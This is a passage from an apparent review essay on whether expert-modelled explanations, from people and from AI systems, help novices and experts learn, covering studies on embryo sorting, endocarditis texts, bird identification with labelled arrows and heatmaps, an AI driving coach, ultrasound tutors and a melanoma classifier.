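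Three trained users also took part, and neither answers nor explanations improved their accuracy significantly. They were already sorting almost as well as the task allowed, so their results can't show whether experts benefit from other experts' explanations.

### Explanations that point to a place

Hegdé and Bart report that explanations pointing to one part of the embryo worked much better than those describing it as a whole. One effective explanation referred to a shadow on the right side of the neck, while an ineffective one was "P is smooth, dark and curvy". This suggests that labelled arrows may work well, since they always point to a specific place.

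However, the ten examples in the paper only weakly support this conclusion. All five effective explanations mention the neck, so the neck may just have been the best place to look. Two of the five ineffective ones also point to a particular part, one to a tail and the other to a groove. In three of the ineffective examples, the expert had chosen the wrong category, so a user who understood the explanation would probably have been wrong too. One of those three nearly revealed the expert's answer by calling the shading "more similar to P than Q", and users who read it were right 2.5% of the time.

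Two of the effective explanations contradict each other. One expert wrote that the neck shadow is dark for P and light for Q, and another wrote that P has the lighter neck. Embryos varied within each category, so both experts may have been describing the examples on the screen. Such an explanation could help a learner with one embryo but not with the next.

The experts were poor judges of their own explanations. They rated how fully each one accounted for their decision, from 0 to 100, and gave high ratings whether or not they had sorted the embryo correctly. They gave 84, 91 and 99 to the three explanations of wrong answers, but only 52 to the most helpful explanation among the examples. Users who saw that explanation were right 78% of the time.

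Untrained users generally understood the sentences in the explanations, but often didn't think the explanations accounted for the decision. Their ratings of these two qualities were unrelated. After three users learned the task, they thought the explanations accounted for the decisions better, but found the sentences no easier to understand. A novice may know what every word in an explanation means without being able to see what the expert is referring to.

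### When the same explanation comes from a novice

For the table's last column, Hegdé and Bart gave the same four users the same material and changed only what they said about its source. When the users thought that novices had supplied it, they did no better than chance, even though they could see the experts' mostly correct answers. They also rated the explanations as harder to understand and worse at accounting for the decisions. Hegdé and Bart see this as a form of the conformity that the psychologist Solomon Asch studied in the 1950s.

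Users had good reason to ignore a novice's answer in this task, because novices could only guess. But users had less reason to ignore the explanations, which they could compare with the embryos.

Larger studies found that presenting an explanation as an expert's had less effect on learning. Hoogerheide, van Wermeskerken and colleagues (2016), in *Learning from video modeling examples*, showed 157 Dutch secondary-school pupils videos about finding faults in electrical circuits. All the presenters read the same script, but some introduced themselves as very good at physics and others as not so good. Pupils rated the explanations slightly higher when the presenter claimed to be good at physics (6.39 against 5.97 on a nine-point scale), but they did not do significantly better on the test that followed.

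The effect was even smaller with written material. Hoogerheide, Loyens and colleagues (2015), in *Testing the model-observer similarity hypothesis with text-based worked examples*, gave 130 pupils identical solutions to circuit problems, telling some that a science teacher had written them and others that a fellow pupil had. The supposed author made no significant difference to test scores or to how highly pupils rated the solutions.

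The presenter's age did matter in the video study. Pupils who watched an adult scored 4.14 out of 8, against 3.20 for those who watched a teenager read the same script. Hoogerheide and colleagues suggest that pupils may pay more attention to adults because they expect adults to know more physics, but the researchers didn't measure attention.

The tasks may explain why the embryo study found a much larger effect. Its users could raise their scores just by accepting an answer, so their trust in the source mattered a great deal. The pupils, however, had to solve new problems by themselves. An expert's name may therefore have more effect on whether people accept a decision than on what they learn from the explanation.

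### The same task and a different one

Whether an expert explains better than a beginner can depend on the task the learner does next. Hinds, Patterson and Pfeffer (2001), in *Bothered by abstraction*, had experts and beginners teach novices to wire an electronic circuit. The experts made more abstract and advanced statements and fewer concrete ones. Novices taught by beginners wired the circuit better and reported fewer problems with the instructions, but those taught by experts did better on a different task in the same field.

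A blog summary of the experiment (zenlex, 2022, in *Expertise*) adds that the instructions were videos and that some novices repeated the original task. Those given an expert's video improved more on the second attempt, but they had done worse on the first and so had more room to improve.

Hinds and colleagues believe the experts' abstract concepts helped because they apply to more than one circuit. If the researchers had tested only the original task, they would have concluded that beginners explain better. Learners can thus do better on the original task with one explainer and on new tasks with another.

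This may also be why Levari, Gilbert and Wilson (2022), in *Tips From the Top*, found that advice from the best players of a game helped no more than advice from others. In a series of studies with 8,693 participants, people received advice from earlier players and then played the game themselves. Recipients believed that the best players' advice had helped more, even though they didn't know how well their advisers had played. The best players gave more advice, and recipients apparently mistook quantity for quality. Because participants played the same game that the advice was about, these studies could not have detected better transfer. Playing a game well also requires much less expertise than practising cardiology.

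### Cardiologists and medical students

The most detailed results on transfer come from explanations of bacterial endocarditis, an infection of the heart valves. *Experts' Explanations Engage Novices in Deep-Processing* (Lachner and Nückles, 2013) tested 68 students of medicine or biology, on average in their first semester, who had taken no cardiology courses. Each student received a description of a fictitious patient and one of four written explanations of how the disease produced the patient's symptoms. Cardiologists with at least 15 years' experience wrote two of the explanations, and fifth-year medical students, who count as intermediates, wrote the other two. The explanations averaged 157 words.

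The novices had 25 minutes to study the explanation while thinking aloud. They then retook a nine-question multiple-choice test of facts that they had taken at the start, and answered two questions that required transfer: why endocarditis can lead to cardiogenic shock, in which the heart fails to pump enough blood, and whether it can cause a stroke. The scorer compared the answers with those of a medical expert and did not know which explanation each novice had read.

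| Average | Readers of students' explanations | Readers of cardiologists' explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Facts before reading (out of 9) | 3.29 | 3.71 |
| Facts after reading (out of 9) | 4.18 | 4.76 |
| Transfer (out of 9) | 3.63 | 5.44 |
| Share of remarks that restated the text | 51% | 33% |
| Share that connected it with prior knowledge | 11% | 20% |
| Share that linked parts of the text | 22% | 24% |
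| Share that reported not understanding | 16% | 22% |

The groups differed in transfer by about one standard deviation, which is large. They did not differ significantly in factual knowledge after reading, and both learned little, getting about one more question right than before.

Readers of the cardiologists' explanations also restated less and did more self-explanation, which means connecting new information with what one already knows. The differences in the last two rows of the table were not significant. Novices who did more self-explanation and linking tended to score higher on transfer, but the correlation was only moderate (0.30) and can't show that one caused the other.

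These results depend heavily on how Lachner and Nückles chose the texts. They had counted the unconnected fragments in explanations from an earlier study, and they took the two cardiologist texts with the fewest (one and three) and the two student texts with the most (eight each). An average cardiologist's text might have a much smaller advantage over an average student's, or none.

This choice also makes it impossible to separate the effect of expertise from that of coherence, which would have required a coherent explanation by a student or a fragmented one by a cardiologist. With two texts on each side, differences in content could easily have mattered as well. A text that described how clots break away from an infected valve, for example, would help with the stroke question whoever wrote it. The experiment does show that novices could do more with two well-connected explanations by cardiologists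 than with two disjointed ones by students.

An independent study in physiotherapy found a similar result. Boekhout, van Gog and colleagues (2010), in *Example-based learning*, gave 134 first- and second-year students written examples of taking a patient's history. The examples followed real performances by either an expert physiotherapist or an advanced third-year student, and were not idealised for teaching. Students who studied the expert's examples did better on transfer than those who studied the third-year student's.

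The result did not depend on the students' year, although the researchers had expected it to. Such a difference could arise if help for novices loses its value with experience, an effect known as expertise reversal. The result only partly supports expert explanations, because an example of taking a history shows how to take one but may not explain any decision.

### Coherence or abstraction

Lachner and Nückles count fragments by representing an explanation as a network, with lines joining the concepts that the text relates. A fragment is a group of concepts with no line to the rest. In their example, the cardiologist's explanation has 24 concepts in one connected group, and the student's has 52 in eight groups. The cardiologist's text is more coherent but also much less detailed, and either difference might help a novice.

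The two researchers had tried to separate these possibilities in an earlier experiment using mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a difference between two groups remains after allowing for a third factor. Nückles (2018) reports the figures in *Erklären als Kernkompetenz von Lehrenden*, a lecture on explaining as a core skill of teachers. Having an expert's explanation rather than a student's had a standardised effect of 0.34 on transfer. Allowing for coherence reduced this to 0.18, which was no longer significant. Allowing for abstractness raised it to 0.54.

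Coherence therefore accounted for about half of the experts' advantage, and abstractness for none of it. If anything, the experts' abstract style seems to have held novices back. Lachner and Nückles explain the effect of coherence with a theory of text comprehension, in which connected text prompts readers to build a fuller mental model.

This conflicts with Hinds and colleagues' view that abstract concepts are what transfer. The analysis is inconclusive because the more coherent texts may also have been better in unmeasured ways. A firmer answer would require versions of the same explanation that differ only in coherence or only in abstractness.

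Lachner and Nückles published both of their experiments, which involved 166 students in total, in a 2015 journal article. The test statistics Nückles gives for that article match those of the 2013 experiment with 68 novices. The article therefore adds the earlier experiment to the record but does not independently replicate the later one.

Their later work on mathematics, also described in the lecture, suggests that knowing the subject also matters outside medicine. University professors gave more reasons for the steps in a solution than experienced schoolteachers, who concentrated more on what to do. Students who read the professors' explanations were better at applying what they had learned.

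The setting can also influence what teachers choose to explain, so the teachers' style was not simply due to knowing less. In another experiment, 54 experienced mathematics teachers read a comic that asked them to imagine teaching either an exam-preparation course or a mathematics club, then explained the same kind of problem in writing. Those who imagined the club gave more reasons.

People can also learn to write more coherently without becoming experts in the subject. In a further study, trainee teachers wrote an explanation and revised it, some of them using a computer-generated map of its concepts. Those who had used the map later wrote a more coherent explanation of a new topic without help. If coherence is what helps novices, designers of AI systems could aim for it directly, without copying everything else experts do.

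### Whether experts can tell what novices don't know

Experts tend to overestimate what novices know because they use their own knowledge as a starting point. This bias, which psychologists call the curse of knowledge or the expert blind spot, handicaps them as teachers. Tullis and Feder (2022), who ran four experiments on it, cite research in which teachers systematically overestimated students' knowledge across many ages and subjects.

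In the late 1990s, Pamela Hinds tested the bias with mobile phones, which were then unfamiliar to many people. According to the blog of the training company OpenSesame, participants predicted how long a beginner would need to learn simple tasks such as saving and erasing a voicemail message. The more expert the participants were, the more they underestimated the time.

Experts may also misjudge which kind of explanation will help, as the embryo experts did. *To teach or not to teach the conceptual structure of mathematics* (Lachner, 2019) reports that teachers undervalue explanations that give the principles behind a method.

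Experts may still be aware of the gap. The radiologists in Kaufman and Kirsh's study expected medical students to know little and adjusted their explanations, though the study couldn't show whether they had judged the gap correctly.

Lachner and Nückles accept that experts have difficulty taking a novice's perspective, but argue that the coherence of their explanations makes up for it. They think the knowledge that causes this difficulty also lets experts connect ideas that an intermediate leaves separate. Their experiment is weak evidence for this as a general claim, because they chose cardiologists' texts that were unusually coherent. Hinds and colleagues' results suggest that experts' difficulty does hinder learners on the immediate task, even when the explanation helps them later.

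The handicap also shrinks when experts receive information about the person they are helping. In a 2005 experiment that Nückles describes, computer specialists gave laypeople written advice online. Some specialists saw accurate information about the layperson's knowledge, others saw random information, and the rest saw none. Laypeople learned more and asked fewer follow-up questions when the specialist had accurate information. Random information would also have reminded specialists to think about what the other person knew, so the benefit must have come from the accuracy of the information.

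With this information, the specialists adjusted the balance between defining terms and describing technical processes. Tutors in clinical psychology made similar adjustments in a later study. Teachers don't usually have such information, so Nückles recommends that they ask students to explain a concept themselves, such as a negative reinforcer.

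## Machine explanations modelled on experts, tested on novices

The main evidence that expert-modelled explanations help novices is an experiment in which Pazzani and colleagues taught 336 students to tell similar birds apart. They ran it to support their case for labelled arrows, which did better than heatmaps, though it is less clear why.

### Learning to tell grebes apart

The students were taking psychology, cognitive science or linguistics courses at the University of California, San Diego, and were not expert birdwatchers. They learned three pairs of similar species, such as the western grebe and Clark's grebe, one pair at a time. On each trial they looked at a photograph, guessed the species and then saw the correct answer. One group also saw labelled arrows pointing to the bird's distinguishing features, a second saw a heatmap highlighting the same features, and a third saw only the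 correct name. Students moved on to the next pair once they had correctly identified 9 of their last 10 photographs.

For every pair, students who saw labelled arrows needed significantly fewer trials than the other two groups. Heatmaps were not significantly better than the name alone for any pair. The paper plots the median number of trials but gives no figures in the text, and it doesn't report group sizes or how much individual students varied. The result is therefore better evidence of which feedback worked than of how much time it saved.

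The explanation appeared only after each guess, so students couldn't raise their scores by copying an answer. This makes the number of trials a reasonable measure of understanding the domain. However, students with labelled arrows had more to read on each trial, so the number of trials doesn't measure how long learning took. Students also took no test after the explanations stopped, so the study doesn't show whether they still remembered the field marks the next day.

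Pazzani and colleagues drew the heatmaps by hand, so a poor algorithm can't be the reason for the result. The students knew where to look and still learned no faster, which is stronger evidence against heatmaps as a teaching aid than a test of Grad-CAM would have been.

The arrows were not generated by a machine either. The feedback always gave the correct species, whereas a real classifier would sometimes name the wrong one and support it with convincing arrows. The students were also learning about grebes, so the experiment did not test whether they understood a classifier.

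The same group later developed some of the missing methods. In *Improving Explanations of Image Classifiers*, Pazzani, Soltani and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict named features such as bill length, then pointed an arrow at the centre of each feature's heatmap. Averaging the heatmaps of several networks brought that centre closer to the spot people had marked as the bill. Experienced birdwatchers said which explanations they preferred, but they did not use them to learn new species.

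### The arrow and the words

Labelled arrows differ from heatmaps in at least two ways. They include words, and they mark a point more precisely than a patch of colour does. No group in the bird experiment saw unlabelled arrows or read the same words in a caption, so it is impossible to tell whether the students benefited from the pointing, the naming or the combination.

In *Feature highlighting enhances learning of a complex natural-science category*, Miyatsu, Gouravajhala and colleagues (2019) taught people 12 categories of rock. Some participants saw a short description of each category's key features as a caption under the photograph, and they learned no better than those who saw only the photograph and the name. In two further experiments, the researchers linked the same descriptions to the relevant parts of the image, and participants classified new rocks better, both immediately and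 after two days.

Combining words with pointing helped novices learn about both rocks and birds, whereas words alone failed for rocks and pointing alone failed for birds. This suggests that novices need both, although the comparison covers two subject areas and two different measures of learning.

Meagher, McDaniel and Nosofsky (2022), in *Effects of Feature Highlighting and Causal Explanations on Category Learning*, found that even combining highlights with descriptions of the features did not always help people classify new rocks. It helped reliably when the categories were easy to confuse and the features separated them very well. The two grebes meet both conditions, so the San Diego experiment may have been a favourable test. Arrows might help less with a bird like the Bell's vireo, which the expert identified from many weak clues.

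Meagher and colleagues also told some participants why the highlighted features occur in each kind of rock, but these causal explanations brought no further improvement. This somewhat supports the San Diego group's decision to work on the "what" and the "where" before the "why", at least for learning to recognise things.

### Highlights that copy no expert

Highlighting parts of an image without explaining them in words can work in some subjects. In *Teaching Categories to Human Learners with Visual Explanations*, Mac Aodha, Su and colleagues (2018) taught crowd workers to recognise five butterfly species, three handwritten Chinese characters, or three conditions of the retina in cross-sectional eye scans. The highlights came from a neural network trained only on images and their correct labels, with no information about which features experts use.

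Each learner guessed the category of 20 images and got feedback after every guess. For those who received highlights, the screen switched between the plain image and the highlighted one every half second. Learners then classified 20 new images with no feedback, an unaided test that the bird experiment lacked. About 40 people took part for each combination of subject and teaching method.

| Teaching method | Butterflies | Eye scans | Chinese characters |
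|---|---|---|---|
| Random images, name only | 65% | 51% | 47% |
| Random images, name and highlights | 67% | 63% | 59% |
| Images chosen by an earlier program, name only | 65% | 65% | 52% |
| Images chosen by the new program, name and highlights | 68% | 72% | 46% |

The first two rows differ only in the highlights, which raised accuracy by about 12 percentage points for both eye scans and Chinese characters. The gain for butterflies was two points, which could easily be chance with groups of this size. Butterflies are the closest of the three subjects to birds, so the two experiments conflict less than they seem to.

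Mac Aodha and colleagues point out that the eye scans were well aligned and had no confusing backgrounds, which made for good highlights. Another possible reason is that a highlight on an eye scan can cover the pocket of fluid the learner has to recognise, so it shows the feature itself, whereas a highlight on a grebe's head shows only where to look.

The new program also chose which images to show. It treats the learner as someone who holds one rule at a time, keeps it while it gives the right answers, and otherwise switches to another. The chance of switching to a particular rule *h* after seeing a set of examples *T* depends on how badly that rule has done so far:

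*P(h | T) ∝ P(h) × ∏ P(y<sub>t</sub> | h, x<sub>t</sub>)*

Here *P(h)* is the rule's starting probability, and the product covers every image *x<sub>t</sub>* whose correct label *y<sub>t</sub>* the rule got wrong. Each factor is smaller when the rule was confidently wrong. The program picks the available image that should most reduce the learner's future mistakes. It also favours typical images and compact highlights.

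This method gave the best results for eye scans and the worst for Chinese characters. The fourth character it chose was an unusual example that most learners got wrong and that may have misled them from then on. Mac Aodha and colleagues then replaced the network's measure of similarity with crowd workers' judgements of which characters looked alike, and rated the clarity of the highlights by hand. These human judgements, which did not come from experts, raised accuracy to 65%.

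No learner in these experiments saw an expert's explanation, so the results can't show whether one would have been better or worse than the highlights. Mac Aodha and colleagues considered using ready-made descriptions, including those in the bird dataset that Koh and colleagues used for their concept bottleneck model, but decided against it because features such as "forehead color" were often too coarse for teaching people to tell very similar species apart. A system that describes birds in a birdwatcher's terms may therefore leave out the detail that a learner needs.

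### What a cleaner experiment would need

Four groups would be enough to separate the effect of pointing from the effect of naming: one with unlabelled arrows, one with captions, one with labelled arrows and one with only the correct name. A fifth group would be needed to test whether the explanations have to come from experts. Its members would see labelled arrows of the same number and length, but the features would come from another source, such as the parts of the bird that most influenced the network. If they learned as fast as the students who saw experts' arrows, the benefit would come from the format, and the expertise would add little.

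The explanations should also come from a working classifier and cover its mistakes. All groups should study for the same length of time, then identify new photographs without the explanations. Asking them to predict the classifier's answers too would show whether they had learned anything about the system.

Some recent research on medical teaching already meets several of these conditions. In *Multi-view AI output variability as a teaching resource in a micro-course*, Fu, Cui and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 52 ultrasound residents to learn thyroid assessment through either a short course built around how an AI system's output changed between views or conventional teaching of the same length. They tested the residents before the teaching, straight afterwards and four weeks later. The course did not imitate an expert's explanations, but the same design would suit a trial of explanations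 that do.

### The AI driving coach

Driving is a harder case than bird identification because a learner has to perform the skill as well as recognise something. In *Effects of Multimodal Explanations for Autonomous Driving on Driving Performance*, Robert Kaufman of the San Diego group and two researchers from the Toyota Research Institute tested an AI coach for racetrack driving. The 41 participants had held licences for at least five years but had never learned to race.

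The researchers took the coach's explanations from four experts who had driven and taught at Thunderhill Raceway in California. They watched several hours of video of two experts teaching on the track. The other two thought aloud and answered questions while driving a simulation of it. The researchers found that a first lesson usually begins with the instructor driving and talking while the novice watches, so they designed the coach to do the same.

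They also divided what instructors tell novices into two kinds of information. "What" information gives the car's position, for example "move the car to the left edge of the track". "Why" information gives the reason, for example that starting further left widens the arc of the next turn and preserves momentum. Much of the teaching concerned the racing line, the fastest path round the track, which is unintuitive for ordinary drivers because it often follows the track's edge.

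| Participants | What they received while watching the coach |
|---|---|
| 10 | No explanation |
| 10 | Spoken "what" |
| 11 | Spoken "what" and spoken "why" |
| 10 | The racing line projected on the track in green, and spoken "why" |

Participants first drove a practice lap and a lap at full effort in a moving simulator with a complete car cabin. They then rode along for four laps while the car drove itself. Two of these laps were slower and included about eight minutes of explanation in total. Finally, participants drove two more laps without help.

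All three groups that received explanations moved closer to the racing line, while the group with no explanation ended up slightly further from it than before. Those who heard only "what" and those who saw the green line each improved significantly more than the group with no explanation, by about 0.3 metres. The group that heard both "what" and "why" did not differ significantly from the group with no explanation.

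However, none of the explanations improved lap times more than silent observation did, even though a fast lap is the aim of this kind of driving. People who heard only "what" gained 9 miles per hour less in top speed than people who heard nothing. Their lap times also improved by about 10 seconds less, though this difference was not quite significant. The other two groups that heard explanations did not differ significantly from the group that heard nothing in speed or lap time. Kaufman and his colleagues suggest that the "what" group concentrated on position and neglected speed. Eight minutes may also be too short for a better line to produce a faster lap.

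Across all groups, lap times fell by about 14 seconds. The paper acknowledges that some or all of this improvement could come from practice, since nobody drove the laps without watching the coach in between.

Participants also rated their mental load on a standard questionnaire. Average ratings were highest for those who heard both kinds of explanation (14.2) and lowest for those who saw the green line (11.9), but the differences were not significant. In interviews, people in the all-speech group described the information as "overwhelming", while those with the green line did not report this problem. The researchers think that turning "move to the left edge" into an exact position takes extra effort, which the line removes. This is plausible, but the interviews support it more than the measurements do.

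Participants' confidence in racing rose by 1.4 points on a scale from 0 to 10, and their trust in an AI driving coach rose by 1.5 points on a five-point scale. Neither increase differed significantly between the groups, so there is no sign that the explanations caused them. Ninety per cent of participants agreed that the coach was helpful, and these must have included at least six of the ten who had received no explanation.

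Comparing the four groups does not isolate the effect of imitating experts, because every explanation came from the instructors' teaching and the only alternative was no explanation. A fair test would need a group that heard equally long and accurate advice from another source, such as an engineer who knew the track but had never taught anyone to drive on it. The green line also complicates the case for imitation. It worked well and participants in other groups asked for one, but a human instructor in a car can only point towards such a line.

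### Trainees learning ultrasound

Research on explainable AI as a teaching method is sparse, according to *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Medical Education*, even though medical trainees are the obvious people to benefit from a machine that explains like a specialist. In one of the closest tests, *eXplainMR*, Wang, Sigakis and colleagues (2025) built a tutor for heart ultrasound. A trainee wearing a headset tries to find one standard view of the heart by moving a hand controller over a desk as if it were an ultrasound probe on a patient's chest.

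Wang and colleagues first recorded five experts thinking aloud on a simulator. The experts often couldn't explain why they had moved the probe in a particular way, and one put it down to "muscle memory". But they worked methodically in small steps, usually a single movement that brought an important structure into view, and kept comparing the image with the standard one.

The tutor imitates this method and adds the reasons that the experts found hard to put into words. It compares the trainee's image with the one required for the next step, names the missing structures and describes where they lie in the heart. It also marks them with question marks and marks wrongly included structures with crosses. Although the method comes from the experts, a program generates much of the explanation from a three-dimensional model of the heart.

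Sixteen trainees spent 20 minutes with either this tutor or a simpler version that showed the correct probe position with arrows and a shadow. They looked for the view without guidance before and after training, answered multiple-choice questions, and explained which movements they would choose.

| Average | With explanations, before | With explanations, after | Arrows and shadow, before | Arrows and shadow, after |
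|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds to find the view | 233 | 63 | 121 | 54 |
| Multiple-choice score | 3.3 | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.6 |
| Score for explaining movements | 6.0 | 7.3 | 5.8 | 6.2 |

The times are for the six people in each group who found the view on the first test. The other two in each group failed at first and succeeded after training. Trainees who received explanations improved more, but the difference was not significant, and they had started out slower. The paper reports that both groups became significantly faster, but those results appear to depend on one-sided tests. With six people per group, neither result would be significant on the usual two-sided test.

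The trial was too small to show whether the explanations helped. It also could not test whether imitating experts helps, because both versions of the tutor guided trainees through the expert-style steps. Not all the trainees were novices. Some had already obtained 200 or 300 ultrasound views, while others had obtained fewer than ten.

### Other trials with trainees

Several other studies measured what trainees could do after using AI, but they tested AI assistance more generally. *Artificial intelligence in radiology education*, a review, describes a trial in which 12 residents learned to assess breast ultrasound images. After training, those who had studied alone scored 38 on average, those who had used computer-aided diagnosis scored 52, and those taught in person by an expert scored 54. The review presents this as a sign that AI training can approach the effectiveness of an expert. The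 advantage over studying alone is large, but the trial was too small to establish that software and an expert teach equally well.

Results with medical students are mixed. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Education*, another review, students who trained with AI on 100 cases became better at finding hip fractures, especially if they had started with low scores. In a different study, students who trained with AI on 15 chest X-rays did no better than a control group. Chest X-rays also require the reader to look for many possible findings, and the AI was less accurate at that. In a third study mentioned in the review, trainees diagnosed brain scans correctly 55% of the time with AI and 30% without it, but this doesn't show that they learned anything, because the higher score was achieved with the AI's help.

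*AI-generated Feedback Following Social Robotic Virtual Patient Interactions and Medical Student Performance* compared students' scores in a practical exam they took after practising on robots that played patients. Students who had received AI-generated feedback in addition to expert-led seminars scored higher, with a medium to large effect, and did particularly well at taking a patient's history. The researchers had not assigned the feedback at random, so the groups may have differed to begin with. The feedback was also about the students' own performance, so it differs from an explanation of a machine's decision.

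### Guidance that experts judged to be expert-like

Other researchers have asked people what they think of expert-style explanations without testing what anyone learns. In *Teaching Clinical Reasoning in Health Care Professions Learners*, AI systems explained the answers to questions about clinical judgement, a job experts normally do. Students read six explanations for each question and picked the most and least helpful. They favoured systems that had been given the course material, often because the explanations were clear and concise.

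*ViStruct* (2025) describes a system that guides people through charts. Given a chart of Olympic medals and asked which country won the smallest proportion of golds, the system picks out the gold segment of each bar, compares it with the height of the whole bar, and then compares the countries. It highlights the relevant part of the chart at each step. Its designers based this approach on published research into how experts read charts. In 225 trials on standard chart-reading questions, the system's output was correct 85% of the time.

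Twenty people experienced with charts then rated the system. Twelve were undergraduates who had completed a data visualisation course, and the rest were graduate researchers and industry analysts. On what appears to be a seven-point scale, they gave it 5.97 for resembling an expert and 6.14 for guiding visual reasoning. Some thought the steps matched how they would teach a beginner but were more detailed than they themselves needed.

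The raters did not compare the system's guidance with a human expert's, so the score doesn't mean the system passed the imitation test. They also judged how useful the guidance would be for novices, but no novice had used it. In Hegdé and Bart's experiment, people who had mastered a task gave high ratings to explanations that misled others, so experienced chart readers' approval is weak evidence that beginners would learn from the guidance.

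## Machine explanations modelled on experts, tested on experts

Domain experts already know which features to look for, so they don't need to learn them from an explanation. An explanation could still draw their attention to a feature they overlooked, or help them notice that the machine is wrong. Several researchers have asked experts which explanations they like, which is easier than finding out whether explanations improve experts' decisions.

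### Which explanations birdwatchers prefer

Pazzani and colleagues recruited 21 expert birdwatchers from mailing lists that report rare birds in Southern California. They showed the birdwatchers photographs with different annotations, including labelled arrows and heatmaps, and asked them to rate their agreement with two statements on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

| Median rating | Labelled arrows | Heatmaps |
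|---|---|---|
| It emphasises the areas I think are important for identification | 7 | 3 |
| I would recommend using it to help identify this bird | 6.5 | 2 |

This is a very strong preference, but the comparison was uneven because Grad-CAM produced the heatmaps, whereas the arrows imitated those in guidebooks. The birdwatchers may have disliked the heatmaps for highlighting the wrong places, and might have rated a well-placed heatmap much higher.

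The first statement also measures whether an explanation matches the birdwatcher's own opinion. A heatmap that correctly showed a network relying on an odd part of the bird would get a low rating, even though a user might want to know about this.

Interviews give a better idea of the reasons for such preferences. In *Help Me Help the AI*, Sunnie Kim and four colleagues spoke to 20 users of Merlin, a phone app that identifies birds from photographs and sound recordings. Seven of the users had been birding for more than a few years or worked with birds. The researchers had no access to Merlin's models, so they made mock-ups of four kinds of explanation:

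- a heatmap
- similar photographs from the training data
- a list of named features, such as "long beak", with a number for each
- boxes around parts of the user's photograph, each matched with a similar part of another bird of that species

They applied these to three real identifications by the app. One was correct, one was a mistake an experienced birder might make, and one was a mistake no person would make.

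Fourteen users preferred the matched parts, including five of the seven most experienced. Users liked both the matched parts and the named features because birders also identify a bird by its parts and teach each other that way. One experienced birder said of the named features, "this is exactly how you would basically learn to ID a bird".

The users also noticed where the mock-ups fell short of what a birder would say. They found features such as "white body" too general and wanted terms like "wingbars" and "rump". Some of the matched parts were feet, which rarely help tell species apart. Several users suggested combining kinds of explanation, for example by adding feature names to the matched parts, which would produce something close to a labelled arrow.

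Opinions of the heatmaps were mixed. Many users complained that they just highlighted the whole bird. But one experienced birder used a heatmap to work out why the app had mistaken a marsh wren for a house wren. The heatmap didn't highlight the areas that separate the two, such as the marsh wren's white eyebrow.

The complaint about coarse heatmaps is partly a complaint about the mock-ups, because the researchers decided how they looked. The users also described what they wanted, and nobody tested whether it would help them. Some users worried that a convincing explanation would make people more likely to believe a wrong identification.

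### Two ways to improve a heatmap

Soltani and colleagues made two changes. They averaged over several networks and subtracted the evidence for the most similar species. The table shows how these changes would work for a photograph of a western grebe, using invented scores and, for brevity, three networks instead of 11.

| Invented importance scores | Bill | Wing | Eye |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Averaging** | | | |
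| Network 1, evidence for western grebe | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Network 2, evidence for western grebe | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Network 3, evidence for western grebe | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| Average | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| **Subtracting** | | | |
| One network, evidence for western grebe | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Same network, evidence for Clark's grebe | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Difference | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.4 |

In the averaging example, network 1 relies almost entirely on the bill and network 2 mainly on the area around the eye. A heatmap from either one would leave out a useful field mark, but the average includes both. Network 2 also gives some weight to the wing, which doesn't distinguish the species here. The other networks give it none, so its average weight is only 0.1.

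In the subtraction example, the wing is strong evidence for a western grebe but equally strong evidence for a Clark's grebe, so its score falls to zero, leaving the bill and the eye.

The two methods correct different faults. Subtraction can't add a field mark that the network never used, and averaging can't remove a feature shared by both species if every network uses it. The researchers tested the methods separately, so it is unknown whether birdwatchers would prefer a combination to either one alone.

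Soltani and colleagues used LIME for the original heatmaps because it scores whole patches of the picture, which often correspond to a bill or part of a wing. Subtraction also requires a rival species. The researchers chose it themselves, but a system could use the species that the network scores second highest.

### Higher ratings but the same identifications

Twenty-six expert birdwatchers compared ordinary heatmaps with averaged ones, and another 19 compared ordinary heatmaps with subtracted ones. Half of the first group had at least 15 years' experience, and half of the second had at least 13. Everyone saw 24 photographs twice, once with each of their group's two kinds of heatmap, next to a plain copy of the photograph. The birds came from five pairs of easily confused species. For each photograph, participants chose one of ten species and rated two statements almost identical to those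 in the study of labelled arrows.

| | Ordinary (26 people) | Averaged (26 people) | Ordinary (19 people) | Subtracted (19 people) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emphasises the important areas (median, 1–7) | 4.0 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| Would recommend it (median, 1–7) | 3.0 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| Correct identifications | 90.1% | 91.3% | 84.9% | 86.0% |

The improved heatmaps received significantly higher ratings on both statements. They raised the proportion of correct identifications by only about one percentage point, which was not significant in either group.

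The design made a gain in accuracy hard to detect. The birdwatchers could already identify most of the birds from the photograph alone, and someone who saw the same photograph twice would tend to repeat their answer. The study had no condition without a heatmap, so it doesn't show whether heatmaps of any kind helped.

The ratings show that both methods, which borrow from psychological theories of categories and contrast, moved the highlights closer to where experts would put them. But the improved heatmaps still scored only 5 or 5.5, well below the labelled arrows in the other study. The comparison is rough because the two studies had different participants and original heatmaps. Soltani and colleagues think a better explanation would also describe the highlighted areas, with terms such as "spotted wing".

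### A melanoma detector trained on dermatologists' reasons

Melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, can look much like an ordinary mole (nevus). Dermatologists often confuse the two from a photograph alone, so an explanation has more room to improve their accuracy than it had with the birdwatchers.

*Human-centered AI as a framework guiding the development of image-based diagnostic tools*, a systematic review, found 26 papers on explainable AI for skin cancer. Seventeen of them used image-based explanations, most commonly Grad-CAM. Only eight used written explanations based on concepts that dermatologists already know.

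Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, built a system that provides both. They first compiled a list of features that dermatologists use. The signs of melanoma include grey patterns and black dots near the edge of the lesion, while a single pattern in a single colour suggests a nevus. Fourteen dermatologists then annotated 3,611 magnified images of 1,981 lesions. They knew the correct diagnosis for each image and had to choose and outline the features that justified it.

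The researchers trained a network to predict these features. It classifies a lesion as melanoma if it finds at least two signs of melanoma, so it is a kind of concept bottleneck model. Training minimised a combined measure of error:

*L = L<sub>C</sub> + 10 L<sub>A</sub>*

*L<sub>C</sub>* is the error in predicting which features are present. *L<sub>A</sub>* measures how badly the network's Grad-CAM heatmap for each feature matches the area that the dermatologists outlined. For one feature in one image, it is

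*1 − 2AH / (A + H)*

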